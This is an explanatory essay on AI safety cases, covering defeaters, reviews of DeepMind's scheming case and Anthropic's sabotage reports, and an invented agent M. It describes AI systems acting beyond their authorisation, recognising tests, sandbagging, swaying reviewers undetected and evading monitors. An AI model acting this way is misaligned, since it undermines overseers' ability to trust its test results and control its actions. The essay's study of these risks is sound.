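# How safety cases handle conflicting evidence before AI deployment decisions

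## What a safety case is and how its evidence comes to conflict

A safety case is a written, step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The usual definition comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment. Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Typically, a developer prepares the case before a major decision such as a release, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator acts on it.

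Unlike a test report, a safety case must argue that a system's risk is acceptable, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). A list of tests passed or good practices followed is not enough without an explanation of why they make the system safe enough. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The paper divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch of a case for a current model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The scope covers who can access the model, which safeguards surround it and how much later improvement the case allows for. If the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

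### Claim, warrant and evidence

The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree. The top-level claim is the one the decision rests on. Narrower claims sit below it, and evidence such as test results sits at the bottom. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems at the consultancy Adelard, explain that "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so the writer breaks it down into narrower claims until evidence can bear directly on each one.

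An argument needs a reason why its evidence supports its claim, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the warrant. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) shows how easily the warrant goes unstated. For example, one developer tells another that a medical system is safe to deploy because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy, and the colleague asks nothing further. A doctor who hears the same sentence needs the missing warrant, which explains what the measure is, why it captures accuracy and what accuracy has to do with treating patients safely.

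Agent M is an invented example of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision. Its developer claims that in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks in real use will M act outside its authorisation, for instance by deleting files that the user told it to leave alone. The developer ran M through 3,000 tasks from its own test suite and found no violations (result A).

The claim in this safety case is that, in use, agent M acts outside its authorisation in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. The evidence is Result A, which is 0 violations in 3,000 tasks from the developer's own test suite. The warrant, which links the evidence to the claim, is the assumption that M behaves in use as it does in the test suite and that the suite resembles the work M will do.

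(Invented example)
```

If M overstepped in exactly 1 task in 1,000, a run of 3,000 tasks would produce three violations on average, and the developer saw none. This is sound evidence about how M behaves on the test suite, but it supports the claim about how M behaves in use only if the warrant connecting the two holds.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Until then they had mostly prescribed designs and checked compliance. Now they set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to show how it met them. Habli and colleagues report that offshore oil and gas took up the method after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. They also note that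 the review following the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 highlighted how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

Two 2024 papers applied the idea to frontier AI, one by Buhl and colleagues and the other, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues. *Safety Cases* sorted the possible arguments into types, and most later work uses its vocabulary. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In a control argument, they accept that the system has the capability and rely on safeguards around it that would stop the harm even if the system attempted it. In a trustworthiness argument, they also accept the capability but claim that the system will not use it harmfully. For systems much more powerful than today's, Clymer and colleagues added deference, which means relying on the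 judgement of AI advisors that have earned credibility. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments, which their safety policies already implied, and to need the other types as models grew more dangerous.

The type of argument largely determines what evidence can weaken it. An outside team weakens an inability argument if it gets the model to do something the developer said it could not do, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. A red team (testers who play the attacker) weakens a control argument if it gets past the safeguards. A trustworthiness argument is the hardest of the three to test, because the developer must infer what the model will do later from what it did while people were watching. The safety case for agent M makes this kind of argument.

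Developers' commitments have lagged behind the research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both added safety cases to their safety frameworks by 2024. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, and by November it had listed them in *Managing frontier AI risk* among the processes it had introduced. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training, but not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

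### Why safety claims can fail, and in which two ways

Kaas and Habli argue that a well-supported safety claim counts as knowledge, but fallible knowledge, because people can be fully justified in believing it and still be wrong. One reason is that a warrant in a safety case, unlike a step in a mathematical proof, usually supports its conclusion only as long as no exception turns up. The other reasons are specific to AI. A trained model can behave in ways its developers didn't intend, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and the same model goes to many different users. Their running example is a system that predicts when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. The claim that it is acceptably safe may hold in one hospital with trained staff but fail when a second hospital buys the system or untrained staff take over.

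Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, meaning that people hold its conclusions provisionally and withdraw them if new information undermines them. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, and his standard example is an object that looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If a reliable witness who saw the object in daylight reports that it is white, the report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. A red lamp shining on the object is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that the object's appearance gave, but it is no reason to think the object is another colour, because red things also look red under red light.

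Agent M now has one of each. An outside evaluator gives M 100 long simulated tasks and finds 6 violations (result B). A reviewer then reads the transcripts behind result A and notices that 20% of them include a remark by M that it is being tested (finding C).

Result B rebuts the claim. Six violations in 100 simulated tasks is a rate of 6%, sixty times the limit, so the claim is false if those tasks resemble real ones. Finding C undercuts result A. It weakens the warrant for inferring the claim from that result, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. M said it recognised the test in 600 of the 3,000 transcripts, and it may have noticed in the other 2,400 without saying so. Finding C contains no violation and does not directly measure how often M oversteps in use.

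The two defeaters call for different replies. To answer C, the developer has to show that test results apply to real use, perhaps with tests that M cannot distinguish from real work. B would still stand until someone shows that the evaluator's tasks or scoring misrepresent M's behaviour in use. Relaxing the limit to 1 task in 10 would not answer B either, because it would change the claim without rebutting the defeater. Kaas and Habli separate the value judgement about how much risk is acceptable from the factual question of whether the system meets that standard.

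Real developers face problems similar to both of M's. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reported on an Anthropic paper which argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations and calls for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A and B differ in much the same way. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

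Sources use the two terms a little differently. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which set out the safety case method of that name, describes undercutting as evidence being too weak for the confidence required. Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way of drawing safety cases, has an extension for disputes that also includes both kinds, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains. A rival approach, eliminative argumentation, splits the second kind in two. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that an undermining defeater gives a reason why the evidence may be unreliable, while an undercutting defeater finds a flaw in the inference from it. If the developer's scoring script had missed real violations, that would be undermining. Finding C is undercutting under either scheme, because it casts doubt only on what the developer concludes from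 the count of zero, not on the count itself. The simpler division into two is enough for most purposes, provided the record shows which part of the tree the doubt concerns.

### Conflicting, missing and provisional evidence

A reviewer who calls the evidence on a system "mixed" may mean that it is conflicting, missing or provisional. Evidence conflicts when two items on record support opposite conclusions about the same claim, as A and B appear to do. It is missing when nothing on record bears on some part of the claim. It is provisional when it supports a conclusion but a doubt about it remains unresolved.

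Missing evidence is the easiest to overlook because it produces no bad result. Bloomfield and colleagues list untreated hazards and insufficient test coverage among their sources of doubt, and *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, gives a mismatch in scope between the evidence and the claim as one reason to record a defeater. The evidence about Agent M has such a gap. The claim is about M in use, but both results come from tests, so nobody has yet observed M at real work. Reweighing A and B cannot fill that gap, which requires new observations, for instance from a small and closely watched trial.

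Teams need a rule for what evidence may support while it is still provisional. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) takes a strict one from Assurance 2.0. Until the team has investigated a defeater and either refuted or sustained it, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Any probability the team had attached to those claims loses its meaning, although figures elsewhere in the tree may stand. The tree for agent M has a single branch, so under this rule finding C suspends the whole case, and would do so even if the outside evaluator had never run a test. The claim may still be true, and result A can count again if the developer refutes C. Many teams will find the rule severe, since reviewers can always raise another doubt, but it stops a developer from continuing to quote a figure while it is unclear what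 the figure measures.

### Whether frontier AI cases deserve the name

A single defeater does more damage when a claim has little other support, and established safety engineers find that AI safety cases provide too little. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York note that the AI literature justifies borrowing the method by its record in safety-critical industries. That justification holds only if AI safety cases also use those industries' techniques, and Feakins and colleagues judge that the AI work has diverged from them in basic ways.

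Their central complaint is that AI safety cases mostly start too late. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest, and document what remains so that a named risk owner can decide whether to accept it. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and the model then passes as safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. They observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they did not crash when tested. A test such as firing birds at a propeller is one step among many.

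Feakins and colleagues also object that Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They reasonably ask how a safety case should then treat a known fault, such as a model trained towards the wrong goal, that would do less harm. Their other objection, which seems less serious, is to a published template for cyber risk in which a claim rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. Bloomfield and colleagues, who come from the assurance tradition themselves, allow evidence to support a claim directly. They admit that their outlines often omit the statement that justifies this step, but add that a real case would need it.

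The best defence of the looser practice is that the older one assumes a kind of system that AI developers do not have. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that classical cases depend on fixed specifications, stable architectures and known ways of failing. Developers discover what a large model can do only after they have trained it. They often have no agreed right answer to score it against, and a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the model has changed without notice. AI safety cases rely so heavily on testing partly because developers have little other evidence. Feakins and colleagues concede much of this. They doubt that many of their field's quantitative methods will work on such systems, they acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the industry standards that other engineers derive their requirements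 from, and they credit the AI work with rigorous evaluations. Buhl and colleagues never claimed that a case like their sketch would be sufficient.

The established standard has its own weakness. The history cited above, whose first author, Habli, also co-wrote the critique, reports the objection that no robust evidence shows safety cases to be effective as a form of regulation. It also says that industries adopt them on face validity. So although experienced practitioners trust the standard, nobody has measured how much safety is lost when a frontier developer falls short of it.

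The complaint about timing still holds, however. Lee and colleagues explain why a developer needs neither a deductive proof nor a frozen specification, but their points do not justify starting the case late. They propose that the developer begin the case at design time and update it from testing and operation, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues ask for. Agent M illustrates the problem with starting late. Its developer has one piece of evidence, gathered after training, and finding C removes the support it gave. If the case had also covered how the developer trained M to respect permissions, which credentials M can reach and who monitors it at work, C would not have undermined those branches. Result B would still have counted against the claim, but the people deciding about M would have had other evidence to weigh against it.

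## Searching for contrary evidence and recording it in the case

People other than the developer raised both doubts about agent M, the invented example, and finding C was in transcripts the developer already held. Authors often need others to point out such evidence. A team that wants its safety case to withstand review has to search for evidence against it and record the results where a decision-maker will see them.

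### Why authors overlook evidence against their own case

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as reasons for outsiders to review developers' cases. Better search methods help with bias, which keeps an honest author from noticing doubts. But an author with a release date to meet may notice a doubt and play it down, so the case also needs a reviewer who gains nothing from the release.

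The standard example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the case shortly before the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. Most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet handed the work over as finished. The project team at the Ministry of Defence accepted it, as did QinetiQ, the company responsible for checking it independently.

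Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, was harsher. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that the task itself creates bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is safe. In hazard analysis, the older practice, engineers instead look for ways the system could cause an accident, which counteracts this bias.

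Defenders of the method reply that a safety case need not argue only one side. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) explains that newer approaches treat safety arguments as defeasible and write the objections into the case. Assurance 2.0 withholds support from a claim until someone has dealt with the doubts about it, which gives authors a reason to look for doubts early. Reviewers can also adopt Leveson's attitude. The reviewers of the DeepMind case set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they cite her for the idea.

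This reply addresses bias better than it addresses paperwork. The Nimrod safety case also recorded open hazards, but it failed because nobody who received it treated an open hazard as a reason to stop.

### How a team searches

The search can start inside the team with little effort. Members of the DeepMind review team each read the case alone and wrote down their doubts before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. Two people then took one branch of the argument each, checked every step, and criticised each other's lists of problems. At the end of the project, the team found that their initial notes, taken together, had already contained many of the problems that the structured work later developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them.

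Close reading exposes faults in what a case contains, but to find what it omits, the team also worked backwards from harm. They asked how a model used inside Google could cause a disaster, then compared the answers with the dangers considered in the case. One route to disaster began with an engineer giving a coding agent too much access and approving its changes under time pressure. For agent M, the same exercise might start from a deleted customer database and work back to a user who gave M an administrator's password.

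A group can do this in a pre-mortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. The leader announces that the project has failed and asks everyone to write down why. M's developer could tell its staff that six months have passed, that M has overstepped in dozens of customers' systems, and that they each have ten minutes to explain how. Staff who would hesitate to call a colleague's argument weak can still answer, because the exercise assumes that M has failed.

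Some companies go further and assign a separate team to challenge the case. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for example, wrote an internal review of the company's first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the announcement of that report, presents the internal review alongside an independent one. Internal reviewers can see unpublished data and talk to the people who trained the model, but they work for the company that wants to release it, so the next step is outside review. Outside reviewers have less at stake and bring different assumptions, but they usually see only what the developer chooses to show them.

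By this stage a team may have a long list of doubts that looks harmless because each one seems small. A counter-case combines them into a single argument, with a claim, reasons and evidence. For agent M, the claim could be that nobody has shown that M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks in use. The reasons would be that M often recognised the developer's tests, that it overstepped in 6 of 100 long tasks, and that nobody has observed it at real work. The developer must then answer the doubts together rather than dismiss them one at a time.

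Language models can suggest additional defeaters. For *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two existing cases and asked it to act as a safety analyst and find every defeater. One case, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 known defeaters, covered the battery of a small drone. Given no other information about either system, the model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had written, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also proposed five plausible new defeaters for the drone, including bird attacks, which occur in practice.

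GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current model would find. More importantly, the 17 defeaters it missed tended to challenge an assumption underlying the claim, such as the assumption that the CERN system was monitoring the right signal. Finding C is a doubt of that kind. The model also produced far-fetched suggestions that somebody had to weed out. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which had newer models review whole cases, likewise concluded that human reviewers still need to refine the output.

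Using the model under review, or a close relative, to propose defeaters creates a further difficulty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for an invented robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. One of the case's defeaters is that an agent involved in the assurance work might leave out hazards or understate doubts. The paper proposes keeping a register of everything the agent wrote that feeds into the case and independently checking each item. A developer that used M to look for faults in M's own safety case would need the same register and checks.

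### Drawing a defeater

The three notations in common use differ in how much space they give to doubts. In eliminative argumentation, doubts make up most of the diagram. The author writes a claim and lists the reasons it might be false, each usually beginning with "Unless". The author then adds evidence to eliminate those reasons, and confidence in the claim grows as more of them are eliminated. The author also puts the rule that leads from evidence to claim in a separate box, so that readers can challenge the rule itself.

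Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation both start from the positive argument. In CAE, claims rest on other claims or on evidence, an argument node explains each step, and a side-warrant states why the step is valid. Reviewers attach defeaters as extra nodes. In the DeepMind review, each defeater was numbered after the node it challenged, so D1.1-2 was the second doubt about claim C1.1. Goal Structuring Notation uses goals in place of claims and solutions in place of evidence. Its dialectic extension adds a "challenges" link, which can point at a goal, a solution, or the line that joins the two. If the challenge succeeds, the author marks its target as defeated.

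The two doubts about agent M (invented example) would appear as follows.

| Notation | Result B: 6 violations in 100 long tasks | Finding C: M remarks that it is being tested in 600 of 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative argumentation | Rebutting defeater under the claim: "Unless M oversteps more often on long tasks" | Undercutting defeater under the rule that leads from result A to the claim: "Unless M behaves differently when it recognises a test" |
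| Claims-Arguments-Evidence | Defeater D1-1 on claim C1, with result B as its evidence | Defeater DW1-1 on side-warrant W1, which states that M behaves in use as it does in the test suite |
| Goal Structuring Notation, dialectic extension | Counter-goal "M oversteps in more than 1 task in 1,000", with a challenge link to the top goal | Counter-goal "Test behaviour may not carry over to use", with a challenge link to the line between result A and the top goal |

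All three keep B separate from the warrant and C separate from the claim, so a later reader can tell what kind of answer each requires. They differ in what an author can leave out. A CAE or Goal Structuring diagram for agent M would look finished with result A alone, whereas an eliminative argument that listed no doubts would be almost empty. Eliminative argumentation is therefore the best of the three at countering confirmation bias, although its diagrams grow quickly.

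The diagram also needs a supporting written record. For their robotics trial, Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters in a table that gives each one's target, severity and whether it remains open. They add that an open defeater marks where the case needs more evidence or argument, and does not mean the case will fail. They had also taken an assumption from the DeepMind case, that people can oversee an AI as effectively as they oversee other people. When they dropped this assumption, they left it in the document, marked it as withdrawn and noted what had replaced it. If M's developer drops the warrant behind result A, a later reviewer should likewise be able to see that the case once depended on it.

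### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It addresses the danger of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The case is an inability argument with two branches. The first claims that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human performer and at least basic awareness of its own situation, such as knowing how its developers monitor it, to cause severe harm. The second claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Literature and threat modelling support the first branch, while five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness support the second.

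Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Each of the six worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clearer argument than most developers do and for releasing its tests. But they couldn't tell exactly what the case covered. It did not define severe harm, so they set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It also did not explain whether internal use meant use at Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

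The reviewers then challenged the branch about what a scheming model would need. In it, DeepMind argues that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by the estimate the reviewers cite, cost 2 billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. In both cases, the people involved had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed, so they caused the harm without needing to hide anything.

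The CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital's is weaker evidence because its loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, so neither directly shows that a saboteur could succeed without stealth. They do suggest that one harmful change, which reviewers might mistake for an honest error, could do the damage before anyone caught it. A model that needs to get past a single check may need much less stealth than the best humans are capable of.

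The reviewers also objected to the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, which means DeepMind has to show only that a model lacks one of them. A model with stealth but little awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and a model with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind show that both abilities are missing.

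For the branch about Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They answered with one of five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of a number. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They gave the situational awareness tests the same two grades.

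The reviewers counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine depend on the same insight, that the model must edit a configuration file before it can finish its task. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, although a deployed agent might learn about its surroundings over many sessions. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful evidence, one in which the model has to cover its tracks and one in which it has to get past an automatic monitor. Failure on a third could just as easily come from poor planning. Agent M's result A likewise supports a claim about its test suite better than it supports a claim about use.

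The review ended with three counter-cases. Each is an argument that DeepMind's case does not establish the safety it claims, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

The counter-case against the evaluations combines six arguments, including that the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, and that the safety case contains no argument to rule this out. The reviewers treat any one argument as sufficient if it is strong enough. One is that engineers of safety-critical systems typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through outside testing alone. That argument would count against almost any safety case that depends on behavioural tests, so it reveals little about DeepMind's tests in particular. The argument about the eleven awareness tests is more useful to DeepMind because better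 tests could fix the problem it identifies.

The argument against relying on human oversight starts with differences between AI systems and employees. A model can work faster than people can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers also grow tired and learn to trust a system that is usually right. Some of the evidence comes from DeepMind's own results. In one test, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection.

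The last counter-case is that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. Test results for one version may not apply to the next, and the model might tamper with the software that tests it. Commercial pressure could weaken oversight, and the staff who run the evaluations might lack training or not be free to object. The reviewers point out that safety assurance in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never relies on product testing alone.

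DeepMind had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' list, including sandbagging and the possibility that models act too fast for human oversight. It called the defeaters it had noted important but expected the case to hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what else a developer should tell readers after recording a doubt.

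The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. So they could not determine whether the company had used the case in a deployment decision or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. They built their own model of the system and their own list of dangers because DeepMind had published neither, so some of the gaps they found may exist only in the public version. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Bloomfield helped to create the method the team used, and several of the team's complaints are about departures from that method's rules, but the objections about oversight and narrow tests do not depend on them.

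### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has had more access. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, its internal review and sample data, answered a checklist of assumptions, and let METR interview key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

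METR separately rated whether Anthropic had given enough information for each main claim, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It agreed that the risk was low, but only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main worry was that a model could act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of the points and answered others privately, but the DeepMind reviewers had no such exchange.

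METR had more serious doubts about the evidence for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disputed two important parts of the evidence. METR thought the model might have recognised that the alignment tests were artificial, and it noted some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its staff, which METR did not expect to detect worrying new abilities reliably. METR recorded its position as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

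METR accepted the conclusion but wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably consider that record, but a board deciding before the launch would have had to weigh the disputed evidence without it.

Through its access, METR also learned of problems that an outsider could not have seen. Anthropic told METR privately that its own test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological faults, and that the model probably performed worse than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments. The second change is sensible because the same team and methods may have produced the rest of the evidence.

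A document that keeps changing is harder to review. METR wrote separate reviews of the versions it received on 11 February and 3 March 2026. In the accompanying post, METR (2026) promised another if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. Later that spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of a broader Anthropic risk report. METR again questioned the use of surveys, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from them. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could automate that research completely. The report and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

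METR's verdicts sound much more favourable than the one on DeepMind, but the reviewers were answering different questions. METR asked whether it believed the conclusion, given everything it knew. The reviewers of DeepMind's case asked whether the published argument established its conclusion, and they did not estimate how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was. The two answers can differ, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is weak. Someone who reads only METR's summary line on Opus 4.6 would miss the "uncertain" further down, so a decision-maker should ask a reviewer for both judgements.

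### Cases that are too consistent

A safety case can also pass review because nothing in it disagrees with anything else. In the paper that contains the robotics trial, Barrett and colleagues call this pathological coherence when the case's writers achieve it by ignoring or suppressing what they should have considered. Barrett and colleagues warn that over-polished safety cases and explanations invented afterwards can be highly coherent, and they offer six questions to ask of a case that seems to leave nothing unresolved. The table shortens their questions and gives an invented example of how agent M's developer could go wrong on each.

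| Question | A bad sign in the case for agent M (invented) |
|---|---|
| Do the authors exclude awkward facts? | The case cites result A and never mentions result B. |
| Do they admit a doubt in one place and neutralise it in the whole? | A footnote mentions finding C, but the summary still offers 0 violations in 3,000 tasks as proof. |
| Do they take other explanations seriously? | Nobody asks whether M passed because it recognised the tests. |
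| Does the case hold together only because they narrowed the system's boundary? | The claim now covers short tasks only, although customers will give M long ones. |
| Do they smooth away dissenting experts? | The reviewer's objection appears as "minor comments received". |
| Does the case absorb anomalies too easily? | The developer explains each new violation as a fault in the test. |

A bad sign doesn't prove that a developer suppressed evidence. M's developer can justifiably narrow the claim to short tasks if it also stops customers from giving M long ones, and an apparent violation may come from a faulty test. A reviewer can use the questions to decide where to ask for reasons.

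Authors may not be good at asking themselves these questions. In the robotics trial, the entry under pathological coherence is "None identified". Yet the authors had left two kinds of harm, from human malice and from the agent's honest mistakes, to separate safety cases that nobody had written for the trial. They had also kept DeepMind's inability argument as one support while calling it flawed elsewhere, which they admit is somewhat incoherent. The trial was short and its case was an unfinished draft, so none of this suggests concealment. But an outsider might well have given more thought to the question about narrowed boundaries.

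Comparing the case with an independent source was more successful. The paper calls this a check of external coherence, which examines where a case agrees with comparable work and whether it explains any differences. The source was guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on employees who turn against their employer, chosen because a scheming AI resembles such an insider. Both documents treated sabotage as a central risk. But the guidance also covered dangers that the robotics case had omitted: the agent might influence employees, help a malicious one become more skilled, or open the company's systems to an outsider. The paper says that, with more time, these findings might have changed both the safety argument and the description of the system.

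## Checking whether two results really contradict each other

A search for contrary evidence often produces results that seem to disagree. Two results contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, and often they can. The two teams may have tested different versions of a model, counted different things as failures or set tasks of different difficulty. It makes sense to check for such differences before arguing about which team to believe. In the invented example of agent M, the developer found 0 violations in 3,000 tasks (result A), and the outside evaluator found 6 in 100 (result B).

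A reviewer can do the first five checks in the table by reading both test reports and questioning the teams. The sixth takes a few minutes of arithmetic. The last two usually need new experiments, so they come at the end.

| Check | Agent M (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Do both results bear on the same claim? | The claim is about real use, which neither team observed. |
| Did both teams test the same version with the same tools? | An update between the tests, or one extra tool, could account for B. |
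| Were the same safeguards running? | A permission filter that ran only in the developer's test could account for A. |
| Did they set the same kind of task? | No. The evaluator set long simulated tasks, and the developer used its own suite. |
| Did they score in the same way? | One team may have counted attempts that the system blocked, and the other only completed violations. |
| Could chance explain the gap? | No, as the arithmetic below shows. |
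| Did the tests draw out everything the model can do? | M may never have had the opportunity to overstep in the developer's tasks. |
| Did the model recognise the test, or underperform on purpose? | M remarked on being tested in 600 of the 3,000 transcripts (finding C). |

### The claim, the system and the task

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) borrows two terms from the social sciences that help with the first check. A measure is valid to the extent that it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable to the extent that it gives consistent results. Two perfectly reliable tests will keep giving conflicting results if they are valid for different things.

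A reviewer can expose this by writing down the narrowest claim that each result supports. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers asked separately whether the tests represented the ability in question, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and how far the results applied to deployment. For agent M, result A supports the claim that M rarely oversteps in tasks like the developer's, and result B that M oversteps fairly often in tasks like the evaluator's. These claims are compatible, so the dispute is about which tasks resemble real use.

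The next two checks are whether both results concern the same version of the model and whether "model" covers the same components in each. Versions that share a name can still behave differently, because small changes in training can matter. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, compares two open models, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. According to their documentation, the two share their training data and differ only in the later model's roughly three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Yet the later model stated nearly twice as often that it might be under evaluation. As for components, DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether "model" meant the language model alone or also included the surrounding software, long-term memory, tools and guardrails.

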